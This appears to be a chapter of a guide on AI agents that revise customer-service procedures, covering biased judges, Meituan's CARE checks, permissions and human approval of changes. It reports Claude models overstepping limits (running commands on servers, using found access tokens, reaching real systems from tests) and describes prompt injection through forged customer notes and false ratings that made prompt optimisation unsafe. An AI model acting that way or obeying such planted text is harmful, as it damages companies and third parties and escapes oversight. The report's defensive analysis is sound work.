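Even a model that doesn't favor its own output can approve its own mistakes. If it has learned that a certain treatment is right, it will recommend that treatment when answering and approve it when judging. For a company that relies on the check, this shared belief is more dangerous than a preference for certain phrases, because the belief may be wrong.

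Familiar wording also seems to matter. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four older families of open-weight models and never let a model judge its own answers. Each family's answers still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other judges. The effect didn't shrink when they controlled for human verdicts on the answers, but it shrank by 61% when they controlled for how predictable each text was to the judge.

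Similarity between models can affect a judge's scores even when the models come from different families. Goel and colleagues found that nine judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after controlling for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

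In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), however, 8 of 20 models favoured their own output, 9 marked it down and 3 showed no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own output down the most. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports no strong sign that leading models were lenient when grading models from their own families. The direction and size of the bias therefore depend on the model and the task, so a company can't assume either for its own grader.

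In customer service, a grader's bias toward a model's style often cancels out. If the company compares two refund procedures and the same model writes the replies under both, the bias helps both versions about equally. It doesn't cancel out if the second agent has to choose between its own draft and an employee's, or if the company is comparing two customer agents that run on different models. Style doesn't affect a grader that only checks whether the records show one refund of $120, but someone still has to decide that $120 is the right amount.

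### How Meituan separates the checks

CARE, the Meituan system discussed earlier, shows how a company can keep its checks separate from the model they check. It serves Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service, in seven markets, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. Jiang and colleagues built it to replace GPT-5.4 in the customer agent with Meituan's own 31-billion-parameter model. A full replacement would cut the cost per service order by 70.5%.

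Unlike the second agents that other companies sell, CARE retrains the model's weights as well as sending faulty procedures to their owners for repair. But its checks have the same problem, because a model that judged its own conversations would approve its own mistakes.

In CARE, an outside model reads the customer agent's live conversations around the clock. It has no access to labels showing which model produced a conversation or how earlier checks rated it, so it can't use them as a shortcut. The first pass ranks conversations by how suspicious they look. Later steps are expensive, so only some conversations go further. CARE sends on the most suspicious ones, but it also includes some that are borderline, looked fine or are of a rare kind, because these may reveal failures that the first pass tends to miss.

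An analyst model then writes up each case and links every claim to evidence, and a separate reviewer uses the company's policy to challenge the write-up. If they can't settle a case, it counts as neither a failure nor a success. The analyst and the reviewer both run on an outside frontier model, so they may still make the same errors.

Jiang and colleagues follow two refund conversations from Saudi Arabia. In one, a frustrated customer never learned the status of the refund, and the agent displayed an order from the wrong merchant. The lookup had returned no order, and the rules then allowed the agent only to ask the customer to pick one. A first review rejected the analysis, and a second found that the agent had behaved as it should, although the conversation looked like a failure. In the other conversation, the customer said that the agent had the wrong merchant, and the agent displayed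 the same order again. The reviewer confirmed this as a failure.

Before using a confirmed failure for training, CARE tries to identify its cause. In the second conversation, the lookup tool had also kept returning the wrong order, so the model may not have been the only cause. Where possible, CARE reruns a conversation with one part changed, such as the model, the procedure or a tool. If the cause remains unclear, the case keeps the label "unknown". CARE also discards failures that turn out to be the inspectors' mistakes.

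When the customer agent's model was at fault, GPT-5.6 Sol proposes the smallest correction to the first wrong decision. The correction may use only information the agent had at that moment, and a separate verifier has to accept it. Meituan trained the latest version on 280 such corrections.

Each new version then faces the simulated tests described earlier. Software compiles these tests from the current procedures and freezes them, and a separate program keeps the order records. Conversations that supplied training failures are never used as test cases. The new version's combined score is the average of its pass rate and its share of conversations without a confirmed failure, and it must be at least as high as the score of the version in use. The new version then serves part of the real traffic alongside GPT-5.4, and a person has to approve its release.

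| Separation | Mistake it can expose | Mistake that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| An outside model inspects conversations | A misjudgement by the customer agent | A misjudgement that both models make |
| Inspectors can't see which model answered | A verdict based on the model's reputation | A preference for familiar wording |
| A program keeps the order records | A refund that the agent announced but never made | A refund that the procedure wrongly requires |
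| The tests come from the current procedures | A breach of a procedure | An error in the procedure itself |
| Training failures never become test cases | A memorised correction | A wrong standard used in both training and testing |

Most of this would also work for a second agent that edits procedures. Its graders, for example, don't need to know which transcripts come from the new version. But its tests need to be based on something it can't edit, such as the company's refund policy. Meituan's tests are independent of its model because they are compiled from procedures the model doesn't control. A second agent writes the procedures, so tests compiled from the current text would come from its own draft.

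### What five rounds of training achieved

The table shows the version Meituan first trained on past conversations and the five versions that followed. The tests had 559 cases. A bad case is a test conversation in which the inspectors confirmed a failure. The last column compares the share of customers who gave four or five stars with GPT-5.4's share in the same period.

| Version | Test cases passed | Bad cases | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
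|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 points |
| After round 1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 points |
| After round 2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 points |
| After round 3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 points |
| After round 4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 points |
| After round 5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | – |

The final lead of 1.7 points isn't statistically significant, since chance would produce a difference at least that large almost half the time (p = 0.47). Jiang and colleagues describe the result as parity. The first version's deficit of 4.6 points was probably real (p = 0.03), so the model seems to have caught up.

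The fall in bad cases is more impressive, but the check is less independent because the same inspection procedure measures the bad-case rate and finds the failures the model learns from. Using different conversations prevents the model from memorising the answers, but the judge is still the same. If the inspectors wrongly treat some correct replies as failures, training will teach the model to avoid those replies, and the bad-case rate will fall without any benefit to customers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated optimisation against one judge can raise scores without improving service.

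The measures that depend less on the inspectors show less improvement. The pass rate rose by only 1.1 points and remained below GPT-5.4's. In the first round, bad cases fell by about a third while the satisfaction gap widened from 4.6 to 8.0 points. The widening may be chance, since the early periods had few ratings, but it shows why Meituan was right to compare the models on real customers as well.

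The first version had a pass rate 14 points higher than the untuned model it came from, but it also had more bad cases (6.42% compared with 5.59%). One reason is that the tests mainly check the agent's actions and the final records, while the inspectors judge every decision, including what the agent tells the customer and in which language. An agent can therefore pass the tests by issuing the right refund, even if it told the customer something false about it.

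Jiang and colleagues explain that imitating old conversations taught the model to complete the business process, but not to avoid the errors it makes once it acts by itself. A model that copies good conversations is trained on few examples of recovering from its own mistakes.

An agent that does less has fewer chances to make mistakes. When the researchers tried another training method on the same corrections, the model learned to hand every customer to a person in its first reply. It passed only 15.1% of the tests, but its bad-case rate was 1.88%, lower than that of the version Meituan released. The untuned model may have benefited similarly, since it left many more cases unfinished than the first trained version did. The rise in bad cases was also only about five conversations out of 559, which chance could easily explain. The clearer finding is that confirmed failures did not fall even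 though the pass rate rose by 14 points.

Jiang and colleagues don't report how often CARE traces a failure to the right component, and they haven't measured how closely their simulated customers resemble real ones. The bad-case rate leaves out failures that the first pass misses, so they treat it as a conservative figure. They also don't report how the inspectors' verdicts compare with those of people reading the same conversations in each language, which would show how many of the remaining errors the inspectors miss.

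## What the second agent may read and change

A test is an independent check on the second agent only if that agent can't rewrite it. The agent's permissions determine whether it can, and they also limit how much harm a mistake or an attack can do. The second agent still needs wide access. To find out why refunds were wrongly refused, it had to read transcripts, traces, billing dates and the procedure.

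The table shows how the invented company might divide access.

| | Customer agent | Second agent | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | The current one | Potentially all of them | A small sample |
| Traces | Its own steps so far | Those of every conversation it investigates | Sometimes |
| Account data | The current customer's account | Whatever the traces contain | Accounts the reviewer looks up |
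| Procedures | Reads them | Reads them and drafts changes | Reads them and suggests changes |
| Tests | No access | Writes and runs them | Usually no access |
| Refund tool | Live, up to $200 | A test copy only | No access |

The customer agent can pay out money, but only to one customer at a time. The second agent's drafts can change what every later customer receives, even though it can't make payments itself.

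According to Intercom, Fin's Operator has the same permissions as the employee using it, so it can't do anything the employee couldn't do by hand. When an administrator asks it a simple question about last week's refunds, it therefore has all the administrator's permissions, far more than it needs to answer. Every employee can use Operator unless an administrator turns off their access.

Intercom describes Operator as working with aggregate data, not individual customer records. But Operator reads the full transcript when an employee asks what went wrong in a conversation, so it has access to anything the customer typed. The documentation is also inconsistent about live conversations. Intercom says Operator can't reply to or close individual conversations, while Fin offers both as bulk actions. A client should find out which is true before giving employees access, because a bulk reply reaches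 customers immediately, and Fin's promise of a proposal for every configuration change doesn't cover replies.

### One customer's message, everyone's procedure

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can mistake the material for instructions. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this by writing text that the model will treat as a command.

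Suppose a customer of the invented company asks for a refund on day 45 and adds a line, worded like a note from head office, saying that the deadline no longer applies. If the customer agent believes it, the company loses $120. Even if the agent refuses, the line can still do harm, because the conversation ends in a complaint and the second agent is more likely to read it. The second agent may take the line as evidence that the procedure is out of date and draft a version without the deadline. If that version went live and 200 customers a month asked for a late refund of $120, it would cost the company $24,000 a month.

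A customer who sincerely misremembers the refund period as 60 days can mislead the second agent in the same way as a dishonest one. Customer text can also reach the agent outside transcripts. Employees can give Operator PDFs and connect it to GitHub or Slack, where a bug report may quote what a customer wrote.

A human reviewer would probably realise that the customer had made up the note, although people fall for forged messages too. A reviewer who believed it would still have to persuade whoever maintains the refund procedure to change it.

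### False feedback

Researchers have shown that planted text can mislead both graders and the software that rewrites instructions. *OET* (2025) describes JudgeDeceiver, a 2024 method that keeps refining a text until a language-model grader gives it a misleadingly high score. At a support company, such an attack could hide a failing topic or make a harmful draft look like an improvement.

*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studied the rewriting step by having GPT-4.1 answer requests and then improve its own instructions over 50 rounds, using a score for each answer. The requests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. After each round, the researchers measured what share of a separate set of 300 harmful requests the model fulfilled. That share started at 7% or 8%, and the table gives the highest it reached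 in any round.

| Requests used for rewriting | Score used for rewriting | Highest share fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Helpfulness | 5% |
| Harmful | Correctness | 27% |
| Harmful, with false ratings in the text | Helpfulness | 30% |
| Harmful, with false ratings in the text | Correctness | 56% |
| Harmful | A score that secretly rewarded harm | 54% |
| 90% mostly harmless, 10% harmful with false ratings | Helpfulness | 18% |

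Harmful requests alone didn't make the model less safe when it was optimising for helpfulness. It responded to the first batch by adding instructions to refuse such requests. False ratings were much more effective. The attacker wrote a high rating into requests likely to produce a harmful answer and a low one into the others, and the model treated these as real scores. Any customer could do this, because it required only sending messages, not access to the scoring system.

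The choice of score mattered almost as much as the attack. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the helpfulness score also rewarded safe answers, and switching to a correctness score did remove the protection. A second agent that tries to raise customer satisfaction with no check against the refund policy may be similarly easy to mislead.

These figures probably overstate the risk to a support company. They are from the worst of 50 rounds, but a company releases one version and can test it first. The experiment also began with a one-line instruction for a general assistant. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may be harder to fool.

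If the second agent read all 100,000 conversations a month, an attacker would also need 10,000 of them to supply 10% of the material. But if it reads 250 conversations about one topic, the attacker needs only 25. The second agent looks for conversations that went badly, so an attacker could reach that number more easily by making theirs go badly.

### Limiting what a planted message can do

The simplest defence is to mark where the customer's words begin and end, so that the model treats them as data. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the highest share of harmful requests fulfilled fell from 30% to 15%, still about twice the starting level, with no loss in the helpfulness score. The false ratings had also slightly lowered the helpfulness score, which could serve as a warning sign, but a company might not notice such a small drop among ordinary weekly changes.

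A stricter version of this defence keeps the customer's words away from the process that edits procedures. One process reads the transcripts and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the renewal date, the amount and whether the agent refunded it. Another drafts the edit from the forms and the written policy, without access to the transcripts. The form has no field for the note from head office, so the note doesn't reach the process that drafts the edit. The forms would still reveal the original refund fault, because they would show that the agent refused refunds ten days after renewal.

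However, fixed fields record only what somebody expected to matter. The second agent needs the customer's own description to find a new problem, but any free-text field can also carry a planted instruction. The company could therefore let the reading process write a free-text report for employees and give the editing process only the fixed fields.

Separate processes help only if they also have separate credentials. If the reading process has permission to edit procedures and is only instructed not to, an injected command may override that instruction. Operator separates reading from editing less strictly, since Fin promotes going from analysis to a fix in one conversation. Its main separation is the approval step between proposing a change and publishing it.

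Decagon's clients can mark procedures that Autopilot must never edit. Jiang describes these markings as part of the guidance that clients write before Autopilot runs, alongside brand voice and writing standards, but doesn't explain whether software blocks the edits or the model is only instructed not to make them. Software that rejects any change to a marked procedure would work even if deceptive input led the model to attempt one. Even with such software, marking the refund procedure wouldn't stop Autopilot from adding a refund to the cancellation procedure.

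Operator has a firmer restriction, though Intercom doesn't present it as a safeguard. It can't edit any procedure with a step that pauses for an employee's input, because its proposal system doesn't support such steps yet. If the invented company used such a step for refunds above $200, Operator couldn't delete the $200 limit, but it also couldn't correct the 30-day rule in the same procedure. The protection might disappear when Intercom adds support for these steps.

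Limits that prevent the most expensive mistakes are safer in the tool. If the refund tool rejects any payment above $200 that a person hasn't authorised, no wording in a procedure can make the customer agent pay $480. The same tool could check the renewal date. This works for rules that software can check, but not for a rule such as "be patient with bereaved customers".

Staged release limits the harm from a bad edit that gets past the other defences. If only 5% of customers get the version without a deadline, the company pays about ten late refunds a month instead of 200. The company still has to notice the problem, which is harder with so few cases. OpenAI says a Presence deployment can include controlled release and rollback, whereas Operator leaves rollback to employees.

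Rolling back the procedure doesn't recover the refunds, and it may not remove everything the planted message changed. A second agent that adds to its own test set, as Autopilot does, may have turned the conversation from day 45 into a test that passes only if the customer gets a refund. The restored procedure would then fail that test, and the second agent may draft the same bad edit again. The company needs to keep earlier versions of both the tests and the procedures, and a record of which conversations led to each change.

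### Tests that reach real systems

A test needs a refund tool that behaves like the real one without paying anyone. Suppose 100 of the invented company's 300 tests end in a $120 refund. If the tests used the live tool, every run of the suite would pay out $12,000, and the second agent might run it several times before settling on a draft. Tests that use live tools could also cancel real subscriptions or email real customers.

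Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows that telling an agent to stay within the test isn't enough. Anthropic found that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. It groups these actions into four kinds: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to escape the limits of a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact.

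Most of these tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Park (2026), in a Korean summary of the report for the developer forum PyTorchKR, explains that Claude usually worked around an obstacle when it couldn't finish the task as given. When a practice form wouldn't open, Claude went to the real one. In another case, it found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and used the token to request data directly from the server.

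The same could happen at the invented company. If the test copy of the billing lookup returns an error, and the settings file also contains the password for the live system, an agent trying to finish the test could use that password to get the renewal date. With the password for the refund tool, it could pay a real refund. The parallel isn't exact, because many of Anthropic's tests gave the model access to the open internet, and a customer agent with two tools has fewer ways around an obstacle. But a second agent that can write and repair connections to other software has more ways around one than the customer agent does.

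Anthropic used the live internet because it is hard to build a realistic copy of the web for testing web search. It also runs each task hundreds or thousands of times, so even rare behaviour turns up. According to Park, Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the tasks might have prevented some cases, but ambiguous tasks are also common in ordinary use. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has checked its security and monitoring.

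Other incidents show that a test's actual connections can differ from its description. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. All of these were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence about customer service. But a customer agent can also treat a real account as a test account if its instructions describe the account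 that way.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside systems, but it found configuration errors that models had used. A support company probably also faces more danger from a wrong setting than from a model that breaks out of its sandbox. The test environment should therefore contain no live passwords, and the network should block its connections to live systems.

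Sometimes the second agent has to contact a real system, for example to find out whether a repaired billing lookup works. Intercom requires an employee to approve every test call that Operator makes when it builds or repairs a connector. Approving each call by hand is practical for a few calls, but not for a suite of 300 simulations.

### Personal data in transcripts

Customers type their addresses, card numbers and medical problems into support chats, and the traces also contain whatever the customer-facing agent's tools returned. A second agent that reads many conversations therefore handles much more personal data than an agent answering one customer. It can also spread that data, because an excerpt it copies into a test or report may remain there after the company deletes the original conversation.

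Masking replaces personal details with blanks or invented ones, but it can remove the evidence of a fault. If the software blanks out every date, nobody can see that the invented company refused a refund ten days after renewal. Moving all the dates in a conversation by the same number of days hides the real dates and keeps the interval between them. Deleting conversations sooner also protects customers, but it makes problems that develop slowly harder to find. With a 30-day limit, the second agent couldn't compare this month's refusals with those of three months ago unless the company kept anonymous counts.

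OpenAI and the client agree separately for each Presence deployment on what the agent can access, what the system logs and masks, how long it keeps the data, and who can see it. A client has to look for these terms in its own contract and security documents.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally allows a company to reuse personal data only for purposes compatible with the original one, unless the customer consents or a law permits it. It also bars companies from keeping data in identifiable form longer than necessary. Using a refund conversation to correct the refund procedure is closer to the original purpose than using it to train a model for other companies.

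Privacy can conflict with security here. Zhao and colleagues point out that a vendor may see only the overall results of optimisation, because individual requests contain sensitive data. In that case, nobody at the vendor would notice the forged note from head office. The invented company could instead mask only names, addresses and card numbers, so that an employee can read the conversations behind a proposal.

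## What a person can check before approving a change

Forged messages, misread policies and lucky test results can all lead the second agent to draft a bad change. The vendors say a person decides what happens to the draft. Jiang writes that people "stay in control at every step" because Autopilot's changes need human approval before they reach production. Fin makes the same promise for Operator's configuration changes.

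A person who must approve a change can stop it, but they can use that power well only if they have time to review the change, see the relevant evidence, can recognise a bad change, are free to refuse it, and are consulted on everything that matters. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a workflow that includes a person can still fail, for instance because that person sees too little or has no authority to stop the work.

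### What the approval screens show

Fin and Decagon describe the reviewer's view in some detail.

| | Fin Operator | Decagon Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| The edit | A line-by-line comparison or a summary | An exact line-by-line comparison |
| The reason | Operator's reasoning, which the reviewer can expand | The issues that Autopilot found |
| Testing | Operator can test the change on past conversations | Validation results |
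| Expected effect | Not mentioned | A projected change in deflection |
| The reviewer's choices | Approve, edit or reject | Accept, or keep refining the draft |

A line-by-line comparison can catch some serious mistakes. If the second agent drops the $200 limit while correcting the refund date, the comparison shows the deleted line, and an employee who knows the policy will probably object. A summary might not reveal the deletion, because "Corrected how the agent counts the refund period" is a true description of the same edit but doesn't mention the limit.

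The error in the draft that counted from "the customer's latest payment" is harder to catch. The reviewer sees one changed phrase, a sensible reason and a set of passed tests. No test includes a customer who also pays for extra storage, so nothing on the screen shows that such customers exist.

A better screen would list the real customers the edit affects. Software could apply the old and new rules to last month's refund requests and show every account where the answer changes. At the invented company, the list would contain the 100 customers who were owed a refund and perhaps a dozen who had only bought storage. An employee who opened one of those dozen accounts would see the fault. The comparison needs only dates and payments, so the software wouldn't have to replay any conversations.

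The projected change in deflection could mislead the reviewer. Without the $200 limit, the customer agent would pass fewer refund requests to human staff, so the faulty draft would have a higher projected deflection than a correct one.

### Whether explanations help

Fin argues that reviewers who can read Operator's reasoning will catch misunderstandings early. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people each, that tested a similar idea with an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

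In the first study, participants saw a list of the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two.

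The second study compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of what the task required. The researchers then built an interface that stated the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants in the third study found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with this interface, but their accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. With twelve participants, this study was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason for caution.

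Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Operator's reasoning about the "latest payment" draft would seem reasonable too, since each step follows from the last. Stating the edit's assumption would probably help the reviewer more. If the screen showed "this edit assumes that customers pay only for plans", an employee in billing could reject it at once.

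### Decisions with no right answer

Many edits to a procedure require judgment, such as deciding how many solutions the customer agent should suggest before it hands a customer to a person. In Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for a task that also required judgment. In the roughly hour-long task, described in KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the analysts estimated what an advisory programme had achieved for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending the programme.

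The analysts made four methodological decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

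Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake here. The agent's preference also had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, and that effect could have been chance. But a second agent's preferences aren't random. If a client tells Autopilot to prioritise deflection, its drafts will tend to favour fewer handoffs. Reviewers who follow most of those drafts may later describe the result as their own policy.

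### Time and the number of proposals

Claude Code normally asked for permission before it ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how carefully people read these requests. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

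An automated classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than usual. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier. Still, its data from ordinary use suggests that people get tired of being asked. Users approve 97% of permission requests, and 62% have turned the requests off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

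The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. A proposed procedure change is more like a plan than a single command, so support staff may read it more critically than the testers read their requests. That makes Perpay's acceptance rate harder to interpret. A manager there, quoted by Jiang, says the company accepts "almost 100%" of Autopilot's suggestions. Nearly all of them may be good, because Autopilot tests its drafts first, but the reviewers may also have got used to saying yes.

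How much time a reviewer should spend depends partly on how many faults they expect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI reviewers instead of people. Each reviewer could look up the lines of a draft, which took three minutes per line, and an undetected error wasted ten hours. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

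When 30% of the drafts were faulty but the instructions said 3%, the reviewers made 7.2 fewer lookups on average. Three lookups caught 48% of the errors, compared with 100% for all nine. Human reviewers may respond differently, but those who expect few errors have the same reason to stop early.

Suppose a careful check at the invented company takes 45 minutes and catches every fault, and a bad change that goes live takes ten hours to fix. Checking every proposal then saves time overall if more than 7.5% of them are bad. To apply this rule, the company needs to know what share of proposals are bad, which it can't work out from its acceptance rate.

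### What a 93% acceptance rate means

During Autopilot's beta test, client teams accepted 93% of the workspaces it proposed, according to Lin. A workspace is a separate version of the customer agent, and it can contain several edits. In one week of June 2026, Decagon's second agent created 81% of test simulations and made 54% of edits to customer agents. Lin later reported that its share of merged procedure lines was 70% by September. An edit can contain one line or fifty, so the 54% and 70% figures can't be compared directly, but people now review much more text that they didn't write.

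In *Should Your AI Agent Get Its Own AI Agent?*, the trade publication CXM suggests judging such products partly by how often reviewers reject their proposals. The table shows why the rejection rate isn't enough, using two cases in which reviewers accept every good proposal.

| Out of 100 proposals | Reviewers catch every bad one | Reviewers catch about a third |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 7 | 20 |
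| Bad proposals rejected | 7 | 7 |
| Proposals accepted | 93 | 93 |
| Bad proposals accepted | 0 | 13 |

If reviewers catch only a third of the bad proposals, 14% of what they accept is bad. More generally, if *b* is the share of proposals that are bad, *c* the share of bad ones that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of good ones they reject, then

share rejected = *bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*

Decagon's figure gives only the overall rejection rate, 7%, and all of the rejected proposals could have been good ones that reviewers disliked. Decagon also lets teams refine a draft before they accept it, and Lin doesn't say whether the 93% accepted includes drafts that people had to correct.

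An employee who took the 93% acceptance rate to mean that 7% of proposals were bad would conclude that a 45-minute check wasn't quite worth the time. If 20% were bad, the check would be well worth it. If employees then checked less, the acceptance rate would rise, which could look like evidence of better proposals.

Jiang writes that every mistake a reviewer flags affects how Autopilot works on the next run. This should reduce the kinds of fault that people notice, but not those they miss, so over time a larger share of the remaining faults may be hard to see.

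A company can measure *c* by planting known bad proposals among the real ones. Airport security uses the same method, inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. Reviewers should know that the company does this, but not which proposals are planted, and software must prevent a planted proposal from going live even if someone approves it. The best test proposals are bad edits that the company once released and had to withdraw, because invented faults may be too obvious.

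Ten planted proposals are enough to distinguish the two cases in the table. Reviewers who catch every bad proposal will catch all ten, while reviewers who catch 35% would catch eight or more only about once in 200 attempts. Estimating the catch rate precisely takes longer. If reviewers catch 7 of 20, their true rate could be from about 15% to 59%. If they reject no good proposals, a rejection rate of 7% would mean that between 12% and 45% of all proposals were bad. A second employee can look again at the rejected proposals to check whether any were good.

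Even experts can miss most of the errors in what they review. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 522 reviewers of a scientific paper found, on average, 2.6 of its nine major errors. Short training courses helped only modestly. A person approving a change to an agent has an easier text to check, since they read a changed paragraph rather than a whole paper, but they also have less time and see reassuring test results beside the text.

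None of these experiments involved support staff approving changes to a procedure. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on overseeing AI relies heavily on artificial checking tasks. A company could get figures for its own staff and procedures by planting proposals.

### Who can refuse, and what nobody asks them

Reviewers can reject any proposal, but the fault that prompted it then remains until someone drafts a better fix. If the company judges a manager by the resolution rate, that manager also has a reason to accept an edit that is projected to raise it.

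The person who best understands a rule may not have the authority to reject a change to it. In *One platform, every stakeholder*, Pahwa (2026) says Decagon's clients can let compliance staff comment on procedures but not edit them. A compliance officer could mark a risky line in the refund procedure and discuss it with the support manager. Pahwa doesn't say whether an unresolved comment prevents a release. If it doesn't, the client needs its own rule that unresolved comments block approval, because otherwise the compliance officer can't stop the change.

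The agents take some actions without first proposing them to a reviewer. Operator's bulk replies go straight to customers, and Autopilot, Decagon's second agent, updates its test set automatically. Lin also describes how Autopilot found and fixed a fault in its own instructions that made it send 10 to 40 nearly identical status messages while waiting for a batch of simulations. This had been happening in about 55 conversations a week. A person reviewed the fix, but Lin doesn't say whether clients can review changes to Autopilot, which writes their proposals.

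The approval may not come directly from a person. Fin lets employees review and apply Operator's proposals through Claude or another connected AI program, which acts with the employee's permissions. If an employee told that program to apply whatever looked sensible, another language model would decide which changes to approve.

### What single approvals miss

Even if a reviewer judges each proposal sensibly, the approved changes can add up to a policy that nobody chose. Suppose the invented company's second agent proposes four edits to the refund procedure over six months.

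| Edit | Reason given | Last day for a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | – | Day 30 |
| Accept requests up to two days late | Customers complain when day 30 falls on a weekend | Day 32 |
| Allow seven more days if the customer didn't receive the renewal reminder | Some reminders failed to arrive in March | Day 39, for a few customers |
| Don't ask for proof that the reminder was missing | Customers found the question insulting | Day 39, on the customer's word |
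| If a request is late, ask whether the reminder arrived | The agent was applying the reminder rule inconsistently | Day 39, for almost anyone |

Each edit solves a problem and would probably raise satisfaction. Together, the edits extend the refund period from 30 days to 39. If 60 customers a month ask for a $120 refund between day 31 and day 39, the company could pay up to $7,200 a month that its policy doesn't require. The approval screen compares each draft only with the version before it, so no reviewer sees the original refund period next to the new one.

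The Decagon client whose resolution rate rose 25 points also accepted a long series of small edits, though nothing suggests that any of the edits changed a policy. If 14% of accepted proposals were bad, a client that accepted 25 proposals would have three or four bad ones in use at once.

Approval also doesn't catch problems that the second agent never raises. Autopilot regularly audits for ways to improve deflection and customer satisfaction. If the customer agent wrongly tells a customer "60 days" and the customer says thank you, neither measure falls, so Autopilot may never propose a fix. A person can't tell from an empty approval queue whether the customer agent has no faults or the second agent isn't finding them.

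Over time, staff may lose the knowledge they need to judge proposals. Decagon's *The new human agent working model* lists the work its second agent is taking over, including reading conversations, quality review, and writing and editing procedures. People move to reviewing proposals, setting priorities and maintaining the underlying knowledge. Jiang expects oversight to shift further, from individual changes to the objectives and limits that staff set in advance.

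Employees learn what goes wrong by reading conversations and writing procedures. A reviewer who has done this work may remember a customer who paid for extra storage, but someone hired next year who sees only proposals and test results won't.

The evidence for this worry comes mainly from software development. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. Some feared losing the technical skills they needed to supervise the AI, but the study did not measure whether they had lost any. People can also safely forget some skills that machines take over. A support manager may never again need to write a procedure from scratch, but will still need to recognise when one is wrong.

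Staff can stay practiced at diagnosing failures by working through a few each month before they open the second agent's proposal. Comparing their diagnoses with the agent's also shows how often the two disagree. This is more informative than asking reviewers whether they feel confident, since the analysts who followed Claude Code's random preferences mostly regarded the result as their own.

### Who answers for a bad change

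A company is usually responsible to its customers for what its AI agent does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that a customer could claim a bereavement fare after buying a ticket, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer, but a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered it to pay about C$812. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a wrong answer rather than a change drafted by AI. Still, a company that blamed the AI agent that drafted a change would face much the same objection. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. An ordinary refund agent isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, though an agent that assesses creditworthiness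 could be. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

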